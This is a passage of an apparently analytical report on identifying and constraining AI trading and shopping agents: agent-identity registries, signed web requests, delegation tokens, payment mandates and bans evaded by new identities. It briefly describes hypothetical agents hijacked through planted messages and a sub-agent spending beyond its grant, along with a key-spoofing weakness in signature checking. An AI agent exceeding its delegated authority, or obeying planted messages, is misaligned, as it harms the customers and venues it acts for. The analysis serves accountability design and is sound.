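Stricter checks would make agents' principals easier to find, but they would also expose honest customers to more scrutiny. The Buckeye Institute (2026), a think tank in Ohio, called the Corporate Transparency Act an "Orwellian federal surveillance program". The Center for Individual Rights, a law firm that represents challengers to the Act, argued in *Texas Top Cop Shop, Et Al. v. Todd Blanche, Et Al* that the Act violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

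A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025 and rejected the argument about searches, according to Law360's *National Small Business United, et al v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. The Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges on 5 October 2026, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026), but this was not a ruling on their merits.

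A constitutional law can still collect too much information. A database of millions of owners' addresses and identity numbers would be valuable to hackers, and a later government could use it for other purposes. Restricting access reduces the risk of such reuse more than the risk of hacking. Leaving the names with banks and brokers is more private and works tolerably well for customers who trade under their own names, but it gives banks no independent record to check a company's answers against.

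Critics also object to the cost. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes reporting as a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners". FinCEN estimated in 2022 that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report, which most businesses can afford. But the estimated first-year total for all companies was almost $23 billion, even though the people most worth finding are also the most likely to lie in their reports.

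The states that are suing reply that criminals use shell companies to keep their names off the record. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) says the exemption covers 99.9% of businesses and makes the law nearly useless. Even a false report can help investigators, because it gives them a name to start from and a false statement to prosecute. The Treasury says the exemption does not compromise national security, and FinCEN still considers the banks' own checks important. But those checks depend mostly on what the company tells the bank, and that information may be years out of date by the time an agent breaks a rule.

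Identity checks can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank estimates that hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity. The US bank rule lets people with no home address give a relative's or another contact's, and it requires banks that rely on methods other than documents to have procedures for customers who cannot show photo identification. In 2025 the FATF changed its standards to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low.

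A venue could apply the same idea to agents by letting someone with weak identity documents run an agent with a small balance, a limit on orders and a deposit that the venue can keep if the agent breaks the rules. The deposit would have to exceed what the agent could gain by cheating before being caught, and the people this arrangement is meant to help might not be able to afford that.

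## Schemes for identifying the agent itself

In the earlier example of 300 customers with the same trading agent, the brokers knew every customer's name but not who had planned the manipulation. Several schemes are meant to supply that missing information by giving the agent its own identity. Their promoters often call this "know your agent" (KYA), a loose name for schemes that verify an agent, its principal and its permissions. Most let a venue recognize software it has dealt with before, which helps if the venue wants to block that software, but fewer identify someone the venue could fine.

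### What an identifier can name

An identifier can name a model, a product, a running instance, a key or a legal person. If a broker asked which agent had manipulated the share price, the answer would depend on which of these the identifier named.

| What the identifier names | Answer in the 300-account case | What the broker could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An AI company's model, on which thousands of unrelated agents also run | Complain to the developer, since blocking the model would hurt honest customers |
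| Product | The trading agent that the operator sells | Block it in all 300 accounts at once |
| Running instance | 300 instances, one for each customer | Stop each instance that is still running |
| Key | Anything from one key to 300, as the operator chose | Reject requests signed with those keys |
| Legal person | The operator's company or the 300 customers, depending on whom the scheme checks | Bar them by name, sue them or report them to a regulator |

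The broker would want to identify the product so that it could stop the trading quickly. It would need to identify the legal person to punish the right party, which is the operator, because the customers knew nothing of the plan. The other identifiers help with punishment only if some record links them to the operator.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly separates the identities of models, configured agents and running processes, and adds a fourth kind for authority delegated by a person or company. It points out that two deployments of one model share an identity even if they behave differently. A configured agent has its own instructions and tools, but an attacker can change its behaviour with a planted message while its credentials stay valid. A certificate for a running process shows that a trusted program is sending the request, but not what the program will do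 next.

Copying is the biggest problem for identifiers of agent instances. According to Otsuka and colleagues, nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without binding its identity to particular hardware. In figures they cite, only 21.9% of organisations even treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. If five agents use the same key, the log may not show which of them placed an order.

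### From instance IDs to identity binding

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. They treated an instance as roughly one user's chat session, so regenerating a reply created a new instance. The ID would consist of a unique string and some attributes, such as the name of the company running the system, a list of past incidents, or a safety certificate. They compared it to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up the maintenance history of that particular plane.

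An instance's ID could also record which other instance created it. If someone's agent ran an influence campaign by creating a separate instance for each target, an investigator could follow the IDs back to the original. User accounts and API keys are less useful here, because an investigator can't use a key for one service to find out what the same agent did on another.

Chan and colleagues considered three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the venue, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. Ordinary web encryption deals with the first, and digital signatures with the second. For the third, they suggested adapting the standards that tie a record of origin to a photograph or a piece of text. Their working definition of an instance suits a chatbot better than a trading agent that runs for months and remembers what it did.

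In 2025, Chan and colleagues divided the problem into identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Identity binding links the agent to a legal person, certification covers claims about how the agent works, and the agent ID became a record that could hold both.

Binding involves authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to the agent or its actions, and either step can fail on its own. When a student rents out a brokerage account, the broker has authenticated a real person, but the trades linked to that person are someone else's.

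Under Mastercard's scheme for shopping agents, the agent can send the shop a signed token that identifies the consumer. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* explains that the agent signs this identity data with the same private key and one-time number as the request it accompanies. A thief who copied the token could not attach it to a different request.

It is less clear which actions should be linked. Chan and colleagues doubt that linking each mouse click is feasible and ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. It probably makes sense for a venue to link orders, payments, listings and messages to other users, because its rules mostly concern these. More than one legal person may also need to be linked. If an employee runs an agent at work, the employee, the manager who reviews its actions and the company could each bear some responsibility.

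Certificates could state which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without approval, or how it handles private data. They are only as reliable as the body that issues them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A dishonest site presumably has more use for a certificate than a site that customers already trust, and certificates for trading agents could easily have the same problem.

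### One signed web request

Web Bot Auth is a method for signing the requests that automated programs send to websites. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is developing it. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the September draft in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. They work for Google and Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites.

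ChatGPT's agent already signs its requests this way, and Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops, reproduces one from August 2025. The process has five steps:

1. *Registration.* OpenAI creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on chatgpt.com. Nobody has to approve this.
2. *Signing.* The agent wants a page from a shop. It uses the private key to sign the shop's domain name, the page's path, the type of request, and the address chatgpt.com. It also signs a creation time, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key, a one-time number and a label for the protocol. The sample request dates from 13:01:38 UTC on 1 August and expires an hour later.
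3. *Lookup.* The shop reads the address in the request and downloads OpenAI's public key, unless it already has a copy. A company such as Cloudflare can do this for the shop.
4. *Checking.* The shop confirms that the request has not expired and that it hasn't seen the one-time number before. It then tests the signature against the public key. If anyone has changed the path or another signed part, the test fails.
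5. *Decision.* The shop lets the agent in, limits it or turns it away.

A successful check proves that somebody holding a key published at chatgpt.com signed those parts of the request. Since OpenAI controls that address, the shop can reasonably treat the visitor as OpenAI's agent. Meunier and Major note that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. The shop also doesn't learn which of OpenAI's users sent the agent.

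The draft also does not require the agent to sign the body of the request, where an order form would put the quantity, though the agent can add a fingerprint of the body and sign that. In the example of the shopper whose agent bought twenty games consoles, a signature that left out the body would prove only that the agent had visited the shop's checkout page. It would not prove that the agent had asked for twenty consoles rather than one, and the shop could have altered its own record of the order.

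A site that checks signatures carelessly can attribute a visit to the wrong company. Suppose a dishonest operator has visited the shop before, so the shop already has the operator's public key. The operator signs a new request with the matching private key but gives chatgpt.com as its address. If the shop looks up keys by fingerprint alone, it will find the operator's key, accept the signature and record a visit from ChatGPT. OpenAI could not detect this, because the shop would never consult OpenAI's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the key and the address together.

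Stolen keys are another weakness, because the draft has no way to revoke them. The owner can delete a key from the directory, but sites will accept it until they refresh their copies of the directory. The draft's sample directory allows sites to keep a copy for a day, and an agent could place thousands of orders in that time.

An operator can also abandon its address and start again at a new one, and a new domain name costs little. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

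### What the payment networks add

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use the same kind of signature but control which agents are admitted to the directory. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that each network keeps its own directory of registered agents, and that each request carries a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells shops that a valid signature means the agent "comes from a trustworthy source". That goes well beyond what the IETF draft claims for the same kind of signature, and the extra assurance depends entirely on Visa's vetting.

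Visa's vetting identifies a legal person, the company that answers for the agent. Registering a company for agent payments requires its legal name, website, city, country and a contact email address. It also requires either a business number, such as a tax number, or details of the company's relationship with a bank that processes card payments. The name of an individual contact is optional. These fields would not identify the company's owners.

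Some smaller agent companies connect to Visa through another firm that registers with the network. They do not hold their own registration for requesting payment tokens, but the firm must identify its relationship with them in every call it makes to Visa. Visa can presumably trace a bad purchase to the right company, though the shop may need Visa's help to do so.

The details of these schemes are still unsettled. For example, Mastercard tells shops to block a registered payment agent's request if it is valid for more than eight minutes, but Mastercard's own sample request is valid for an hour.

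### Other registries and standards

The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry body, is developing the Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS). Vouched, an identity-verification company, donated the original specification in March 2026. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* describes two main components: decentralised identifiers, which holders can create without applying to a central registry, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder. A credential's value depends on who signed it. KYA-OS has three levels of conformance, and the lowest accepts existing logins. Support for revocation starts at the second level, so a venue that accepted any "KYA-OS agent" might admit some whose credentials nobody could revoke.

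ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It represents each agent as a token that points to a file describing what the agent does and how to contact it. Anyone with a crypto wallet can register an agent without proving their identity. Separate registries hold customers' feedback and the results of outside checks. The entries are public and hard to erase, which makes an agent's history easy to inspect. But the owner can transfer the token, so an agent with a good record could get a new owner and keep its identifier.

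*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. In November 2026 it proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would enter each agent in an independent registry as a "legal object" attached to at least one identified person or company. Software would then check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms as the agent worked.

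The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. Otsuka and colleagues report that by April 2026 its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on agent identity with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementing them. In February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had begun a broader initiative on standards for agents.

| Scheme | Who issues the identity | Whether it verifies a legal person | Who can revoke it | Adoption |
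|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, after approving the agent | Yes, the company behind the agent | Visa, through its control of the registry | Open to agents and shops since October 2025 |
| KYA-OS | Any organisation that issues a suitable credential | Only if the issuer does | The issuer, from the second level up | Prototypes and demonstrations |
| ERC-8004 | A program on the blockchain, to anyone who pays the transaction fee | No | No central authority | Running on Ethereum's main network since January 2026 |
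| AULA | An independent registry | Yes, at least one person or company | Undecided, because the registry's governance is an open question | A proposal, not yet tested in practice |
| NIST's work | Nobody, since NIST writes guidance | Not applicable | Not applicable | A concept paper and a standards initiative |

Visa's is the only scheme in the table that both operates today and verifies a company. Removal from its registry could also be a serious sanction for a business that sells shopping agents, because it would affect sales at every shop that relies on the registry, not just at a single shop that blocks the agent.

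Visa, a private company with its own commercial interests, decides which agents to approve under its protocol. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa did not disclose at launch its detailed criteria, whether it charged for approval, or how many agents it had approved. The article raised the possibility that Visa would favour large technology companies or come under pressure to exclude competitors' agents. It also noted that Visa had not explained who would pay when an agent made an unauthorised purchase.

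Removing an agent from one payment network may soon affect its operator's access to others. Digital Transactions (2026) reported in September that Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International had begun work on a shared know-your-agent framework. If they also shared decisions to remove an agent, its operator could not simply switch networks, and a mistaken removal would do more damage.

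### Operators who do not enrol

The main objection to all these schemes is that a valid signature shows control of a key, not who is answerable for its use. People who intend to break rules also have little reason to enrol. The operator of the 300 trading agents could leave their requests unsigned, or give each copy its own address and key so that they appeared unrelated. It could also enrol openly through a company with no assets. The Ohio company that sold phone chargers has a legal name and a tax number, so it could complete that part of Visa's form but might still be unable to pay a fine.

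This objection is right about deliberate offenders, but many breaches are accidents. Most of CME's cases against firms for their automated systems concerned malfunctions, and those firms were not hiding. Signatures help a shop block a faulty agent and alert its developer, even though a criminal could avoid signing.

Supporters of registration can reply that venues are free to turn away unregistered agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends that organisations accept only registered agents, and it discusses making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. The operator of the 300 agents would then have to identify itself or stay out.

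Whether a venue can require agents to present a credential depends partly on how they connect. A broker that gives agents a dedicated connection, as Robinhood does, can demand any credential before opening that connection. A shop can't do this as easily on its website because people use the site too. Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a site can't infer anything about the sender from a missing one. An agent running in a shopper's own browser, like Perplexity's Comet, can look much like the shopper. If the shop refused all unsigned requests, it would lose nearly all its human customers.

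It would also turn away some well-known agents. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep using older checks, such as checking the internet address a request comes from.

Venues may also not want to refuse unregistered agents. Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* says that the company's Agent Pay framework requires agents to register before any transaction on its network. But Mastercard's guide for shops also discusses agents that people run themselves with open-source software such as OpenClaw. Mastercard calls these people "real consumers" and advises shops not to block an agent solely because it is unregistered, but to apply the same card checks as for any other online purchase. The two statements are compatible if the requirement covers only Agent Pay. Registration would then be optional for anyone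 with a card, because an unregistered agent can still enter the card number in an ordinary payment form.

Mastercard's advice is sensible for preventing payment fraud, because the card checks protect the shop whoever is buying. The shop usually bears the cost of a fraudulent online payment, so it has a reason to be careful. A business has a much weaker incentive to be careful when the harm falls on others. An exchange earns fees on a manipulator's trades, while other traders bear the losses. A marketplace earns commission on chargers that overheat in customers' homes. These venues would lose income by refusing unregistered agents, and some of the business would go to competitors with weaker checks.

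Amazon has commercial reasons to refuse agents, and it has blocked those from Perplexity and Meta, two companies that anyone can identify and sue. So a venue's willingness to refuse agents is a poor guide to whether those agents are accountable. Voluntary refusal will probably work best where the venue loses money when agents misbehave. Elsewhere, lawmakers may have to penalise venues that skip identity checks, as the INFORM Consumers Act does for marketplaces that fail to identify large sellers.

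For now, rewarding agents for registering may achieve more than excluding those that don't. According to Mastercard, American Express covers cardholders' losses from an agent's mistakes if the agent is registered. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that lets registered agents past a shop's defences against bots. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggested that services could limit how often agents without IDs make financial transactions, but thought these agents should still have access. That is a reasonable compromise for shopping, but it would do less to stop the spoofing in the $5,000 account, because a rate limit might well permit fifty small rounds of trades.

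### Names that only a court can reveal

An individual who builds an agent may have good reasons not to attach their name to everything it does. Meunier and Major recommend that a signing key represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person would let websites track that person. Chan and colleagues write that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers.

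A pseudonymous credential would let the venue know the customer by a code name while an identity company keeps the real name. The company would check the customer's passport, record the result, and sign a credential for the agent's key stating that the agent acts for a verified adult. The agent would present this credential with each order. If the agent broke a rule, the venue could block the credential at once and keep the signed requests as evidence. A regulator or court could then order the identity company to disclose the customer's name.

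A related method, the group signature, lets anyone check that some member of a group signed a message, but only a designated party can find out which member. A venue then could not use the signatures to build a profile of one customer, but it would also be harder for the venue to notice that the same customer had misbehaved twice.

The hardest question is when to reveal an operator's name. If the anonymous operator of the MJ Rathbun agent had held a pseudonymous credential, a court could have identified them. But a rude blog post like that agent's is often lawful, and an operator whose agent published embarrassing facts about a powerful company would need protection from being identified in the same way. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and under what conditions. Requiring a court to find a plausible legal claim first would protect most critics, but it would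 also shield many operators who break a venue's private rules, because those breaches are not unlawful.

Cost is another limit. A court application to unmask the trading agent's owner could easily cost more than the $2,000 the agent gained, so nobody would bother to make one. For small penalties, a deposit would be more practical.

The identity company also becomes a weak point. Hackers would have a reason to attack it, and a company abroad might ignore a court order. Even after a lawful disclosure, whoever obtains a user's identity can pass it on, as Chan and colleagues point out. The company would also have to keep its records long enough to be useful. Banks have a legal duty to do this, but an identity company that is not a financial firm might not. If it deleted its files or went out of business, the credential would still carry a valid signature, but nobody could find the person behind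 it.

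## Delegated authority: proving what an agent was allowed to do

A court order that reveals the name behind a pseudonymous credential may not settle the main dispute, because the customer can admit that the agent was theirs but deny letting it place the trade. A record of authority, unlike an identity record, should show what the agent was allowed to do, who allowed it and until when. A broker that knows whose agent it is dealing with may still accept an order a day after the customer withdrew permission.

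### Actual and apparent authority

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another may act on their behalf and under their control. Suppose a bakery tells its buyer to spend no more than $1,000 on any order, and the buyer orders $1,500 of flour from a regular supplier.

Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, according to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. Suppose a bakery's buyer orders flour, knowing that the order exceeds a limit the bakery has set. The buyer has no actual authority for this order but may have apparent authority, which depends on what the supplier reasonably believes because of something the bakery said or did. If the bakery has let the buyer place orders for years without mentioning a limit to the supplier, it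 will probably have to pay for the flour. It can then try to recover its loss from the buyer.

These rules don't fit an AI agent well. Both the principal and the agent must be persons, and the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A program can't agree to act for anyone, and the customer can't recover a loss from it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore advise against applying agency law to software directly. They use it to identify problems for engineers to prevent, such as agents that exceed their authority. A shop's programming interface, for example, can refuse an order that a disobedient human might have placed. Kolt (2026) also uses agency law to identify problems, but doubts that monitoring and incentives will work well on agents whose decisions are fast and hard to interpret.

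Treating the program as an instrument tends to make the customer more responsible, because nobody can easily blame a tool for disobeying.

### Contracts made by software

US law already binds people to contracts that their software makes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) notes that 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Under Minnesota's version of section 14 (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated Transactions*), two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms, and a program can also form a contract with a person.

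A shopper whose agent buys shoes from an automated checkout therefore can't escape the contract just because no human read it. But section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so the shopper could still raise the usual objections, such as fraud by the shop.

Under UETA, a person who makes an error while dealing with a program may also be able to undo it if the program gave them no chance to correct it. This helps a shopper who mistypes a quantity on a shop's website, but it is less clear whether it helps one whose own agent orders the wrong thing. UETA only governs whether the shopper has a contract with the shop, so a venue that wants to punish the shopper needs some other rule.

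### What OAuth assumes

Many websites and apps already delegate access through a standard called OAuth. South and colleagues give the example of someone who wants an online calendar to read their itinerary from an airline. The user logs in to the airline and approves the request. The airline then gives the calendar a token, a piece of data it presents with each later request, so it never needs the user's password. The token limits the calendar to certain kinds of access, called scopes.

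Otsuka and colleagues point out that this design assumes a human is there to consent and that authority passes only once, from the user to one app. A trading agent may need new access when nobody is available to approve it, or may hand part of its task to another agent. Developers often respond by letting agents reuse the customer's token or by giving them broad API keys, and both make it harder to trace what an agent did.

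Extensions to OAuth solve part of the problem. One sends a request for approval to the user's phone, but nobody can sensibly approve thousands of requests. Another, called token exchange, lets an agent trade the user's token for a new one that names the user and the agent separately. *AIP* (2026) objects that the new token contains no record of the original chain of authority. The standard does let a token list each party in turn, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, but a server can leave the list out.

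Even a complete list of the agents in a delegation chain doesn't limit what each agent may do. Token exchange can give a program wider access than an intermediary in the chain had, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). *Bounded Agents* adds that a token may let an agent read documents and send email without forbidding it from emailing confidential documents to outsiders.

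### Three linked tokens

South and colleagues propose to keep OAuth and add records designed for agents. Their scheme has three tokens:

1. The *user ID token* identifies the user, as in an ordinary login through a company such as Google.
2. The *agent ID token* identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
3. The *delegation token* states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It also contains a fingerprint of each of the other two tokens, and the user signs it.

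The user logs in to the identity provider, registers the agent and signs the delegation token. When the agent contacts a broker, the broker checks that the signatures are valid and that the three tokens match. If the customer had ruled out shares priced below $5, the broker could have stopped the agent in the $5,000 account from trading a $2 share.

The identity provider could also track which services each agent uses, and the user might have to authorise the agent separately at every service. South and colleagues therefore consider verifiable credentials, which the user or agent can present directly to the broker. The agent could show that it is allowed to trade shares without revealing the customer's other instructions. But developers have fewer tested tools for renewing and revoking these credentials, so South and colleagues expect a mix of the two methods to be most practical.

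### Signed mandates for purchases

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). AP2 records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, from a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Each can be "open", with limits on a future purchase, or "closed", for one exact purchase.

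AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a shopper who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The purchase would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that specify the shoes, the acceptable shops, the maximum price and an expiry time.
2. A screen controlled by ordinary software, not by an AI model, shows the mandates to the shopper, who approves and signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
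3. When the price falls to $95, the shop signs a checkout that lists the shoes and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout.
5. The shop checks the purchase against the open checkout mandate. The company that supplies the payment credentials, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate.
6. The shop and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

Mandates would have helped in the earlier case of the agent that bought twenty games consoles. If the shopper had signed a mandate for one console, the shop should have refused the order. If the mandate had been for twenty, the shop would have known that the shopper had approved all twenty.

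AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign the mandates instead of the shopper, but this makes the evidence weaker. The mandates then prove only that the provider vouched for the shopper's consent, and the provider may be the company whose agent made the mistake. AP2 leaves the details of resolving disputes to others.

Other payment companies are working on similar evidence. Mastercard has contributed a scheme called Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes it as a way for card issuers and shops to verify what a user approved. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for agents' card payments. The framework would let the parties to a payment access information about what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

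### One credential for each payment

In *Provable Authority* (2026), Blackburn, Hines and colleagues describe a protocol from their company, ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software. A business using the protocol keeps a permanent record of each grant of authority to an agent, including who made the grant, its purpose, its limits and whether the agent may pass it on. The agent can't pay anyone just by presenting this record, because the business may have since changed or revoked the grant.

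For each payment, the system computes a fingerprint of the details, checks that the grant is still valid, and reserves the amount from the agent's remaining limit. It then issues a credential that works once, for that payment only, and expires within minutes. The payment system recomputes the fingerprint and refuses the payment if anyone has changed the amount or the recipient.

In an example from *Provable Authority*, a finance director lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-computing suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent pays a $3,800 invoice without asking anyone. Later, when only $5,000 of the month's limit remains, it proposes two $4,000 payments at once. The system reserves the money for one payment before checking the other, so only one goes through. Both would go through if the system checked them against the balance before deducting either. A $50,000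 payment to a new supplier needs approval from the director and a second person. Their approval covers only that payment and doesn't raise the agent's limit.

This illustrates the design but does not test it, and the paper was written by executives of the company that would sell it. They acknowledge that an attacker who compromised ChainIT's signing systems could defeat the design.

### A sub-agent that overspends

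AP2's specification doesn't cover agents that pass mandates to one another, and the finance director in ChainIT's example forbids the agent from delegating. Other proposals deal with chains of agents. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), an agent that delegates must sign a new grant no wider than its own, and whoever verifies a request checks every grant in the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes a limit on the chain's length. A limit of zero forbids delegation, and a limit of one lets the agent delegate but not its sub-agent.

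Suppose a customer permits an agent to buy shares worth up to $1,000 a day. The agent passes $300 of that to a sub-agent that specialises in energy companies, and the sub-agent places an order for $500. A good set of records would contain the following:

| Record | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's grant | The customer | The agent's key, permission to buy listed shares, the $1,000 daily limit, an expiry date, and permission to delegate once |
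| Agent's grant | The agent | The sub-agent's key, permission to buy energy shares, a $300 limit for today, a ban on further delegation, and a link to the customer's grant |
| Order | The sub-agent | The share, the quantity, the $500 total, the time, and links to both grants |
| Decision | The broker | The limits it checked, how much of each remained, and whether it accepted the order |

The broker should refuse the order because $500 is more than $300. If it checked only the customer's grant, it would accept the order, because $500 is less than $1,000. The agent's operator might be able to stop the order before it reached the broker, but the broker's check would work even if the operator were careless or dishonest.

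The broker also needs to keep a running total of the sub-agent's orders. Otherwise the sub-agent could place five $100 orders, each below its limit, when the broker should refuse the fourth. If the sub-agent used two brokers, neither would know the total unless they shared their records.

Making each grant smaller than the one above it doesn't protect the customer's overall limit either. An agent with a $1,000 daily limit could give $300 each to ten sub-agents, which could spend $3,000 between them. To prevent this, the broker has to count each purchase against every grant in the chain. Once a sub-agent had spent $300, the agent and its other sub-agents would have $700 left for the day.

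If the broker fills the $500 order anyway, the records could implicate different parties:

- If the broker received both grants, it failed to enforce the $300 limit, and the sub-agent's operator is responsible for exceeding it.
- If the agent wrote $500 in its grant by mistake, the sub-agent stayed within its limit, and the agent's operator is responsible.
- If the agent lent the sub-agent its own key, the records show only an ordinary $500 purchase by the agent. Its operator is at fault for sharing the key, but perhaps nobody will find out.

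The customer's own limit is intact in all three cases, so the customer will probably have to pay for the shares. They could try to recover any loss from the party at fault, but a broker with terms like Robinhood's would reply that the customer had accepted the risk.

Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for tracing a chain of delegations back to a human, and no shared vocabulary that services could use to compare permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a few early proposals agree on the main principles, including preserving the chain and narrowing authority at each step. There is still no agreed way to describe a task precisely enough for software and clearly enough for users. Dollar limits are easy to compare, but two brokers might disagree about whether a uranium miner is an energy company.

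### Revoked and stolen permissions

Suppose the customer revokes the agent's grant at 10:00, but the broker last updated its list of revoked grants at 9:58. If the broker accepts a list up to 15 minutes old, it could keep accepting the agent's orders until 10:13. *Provable Authority* bases the maximum age on the transaction's risk and the organisation's policy, and requires a live check for high-risk payments.

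*AGENTCAP* requires checking every grant in the chain each time, so revoking the agent's grant would also stop its sub-agents. However, an outage in the revocation service could stop all the agents from trading, including those that urgently needed to sell. Short expiry dates reduce the need for revocation, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. Revocation may not withdraw orders the agent has already placed, so the broker should cancel those separately.

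If a token is tied to a secret key, as in Mastercard's scheme for shopping agents, a thief can't use a stolen copy without the key. Otsuka and colleagues also describe vaults that keep credentials away from the agent and either make each request on its behalf or give it a short-lived token for that request.

These measures don't help much against a planted message, because a hijacked agent's credentials stay valid and its orders may be within its limits. The delegation records would then point to the customer, who would need the agent's logs to show what had happened.

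### Vague instructions

A broker cannot check an order against the instruction "make this money grow." South and colleagues consider plain language too imprecise to be the only control on an agent. They suggest that a model translate the user's instructions into exact rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. For example, "make this money grow, but nothing risky" might become a list of permitted shares, a daily limit and a ban on borrowing.

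The user may miss a mistake in the translation, especially if the list is long. People who receive many approval requests start approving them without reading, so asking the user to approve every doubtful action doesn't solve this. South and colleagues recommend concentrating on limiting which accounts, data and tools the agent can use, since software can enforce those limits more reliably than limits on tasks.

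AP2 requires the agent to tell the user how it has interpreted their purchase instructions before the user leaves. A shop that finds the instructions too vague can require the user to return and confirm the purchase. This works for buying a pair of shoes, but a customer can't confirm in advance every trade an agent might make overnight.

If the agent breaks the law, the customer could argue that even a vague instruction has unstated limits. A human employee told to make money grow should realise the employer doesn't want them to commit a crime. The argument is more convincing from a customer whose app offered no way to set limits than from one who could have set them and didn't.

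### Whether records settle responsibility

South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce disputes about whether an agent had authority. This is plausible for the $500 order, where the answer depends on a number everyone can read. The records would also weaken claims of apparent authority, because a broker that has received a $300 limit can't reasonably believe that the sub-agent may spend $500. Brokers would therefore have a reason to check the limits they receive, but they may also be reluctant to accept detailed limits.

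Delegation records are less useful to a venue that wants to punish the customer, and they may even help the customer avoid punishment. A customer could easily write "do not manipulate the market" in every grant, keep the profits if the agent manipulated it anyway, and produce the grant if the venue complained. This defence should fail under strict liability, where private limits on an agent's authority are irrelevant. If the charge is failure to supervise, the venue should ask whether anything enforced the prohibition. A cap on cancelled orders applied by the broker's software would be much better evidence of care than an instruction that no software could check.

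A manipulative trade can also be fully authorised. The customer with the $5,000 account might have signed a grant that let the agent buy and sell any listed share and cancel its orders. Every order in the fifty rounds of spoofing would then have been within the agent's authority. A spending limit might not count the misleading bids, because nobody filled them. If the broker reserved money for each bid, as ChainIT's system does for payments, the bids for 1,500 shares would tie up almost $3,000. A limit below that amount would block them, but the agent could place smaller bids and recover the reserved money each time it cancelled them.

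Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their records alone don't guarantee how responsibility will be allocated. In the spoofing case, the records wouldn't show why the agent cancelled its bids.

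## Returning under a new identity after a ban

A venue that bans someone has to recognise them if they come back. Online services had this problem long before AI agents. Ford and Strauss, two researchers at MIT, pointed out that a person banned for sending spam from a free email account can open another. They blamed the problem on how easily people can discard online identities, rather than on anonymity itself.

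### Many identities at once, or one after another

In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term in a study of networks that store copies of a file on several strangers' computers. The copies protect the file only if the strangers are different people. Venues have the same problem wherever a rule applies to each account separately. If a broker caps how many orders each account may cancel in an hour, a customer with ten accounts gets ten times the limit.

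Re-entry means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a clean one. The person needs only one account at a time, and the venue no longer knows what they did before.

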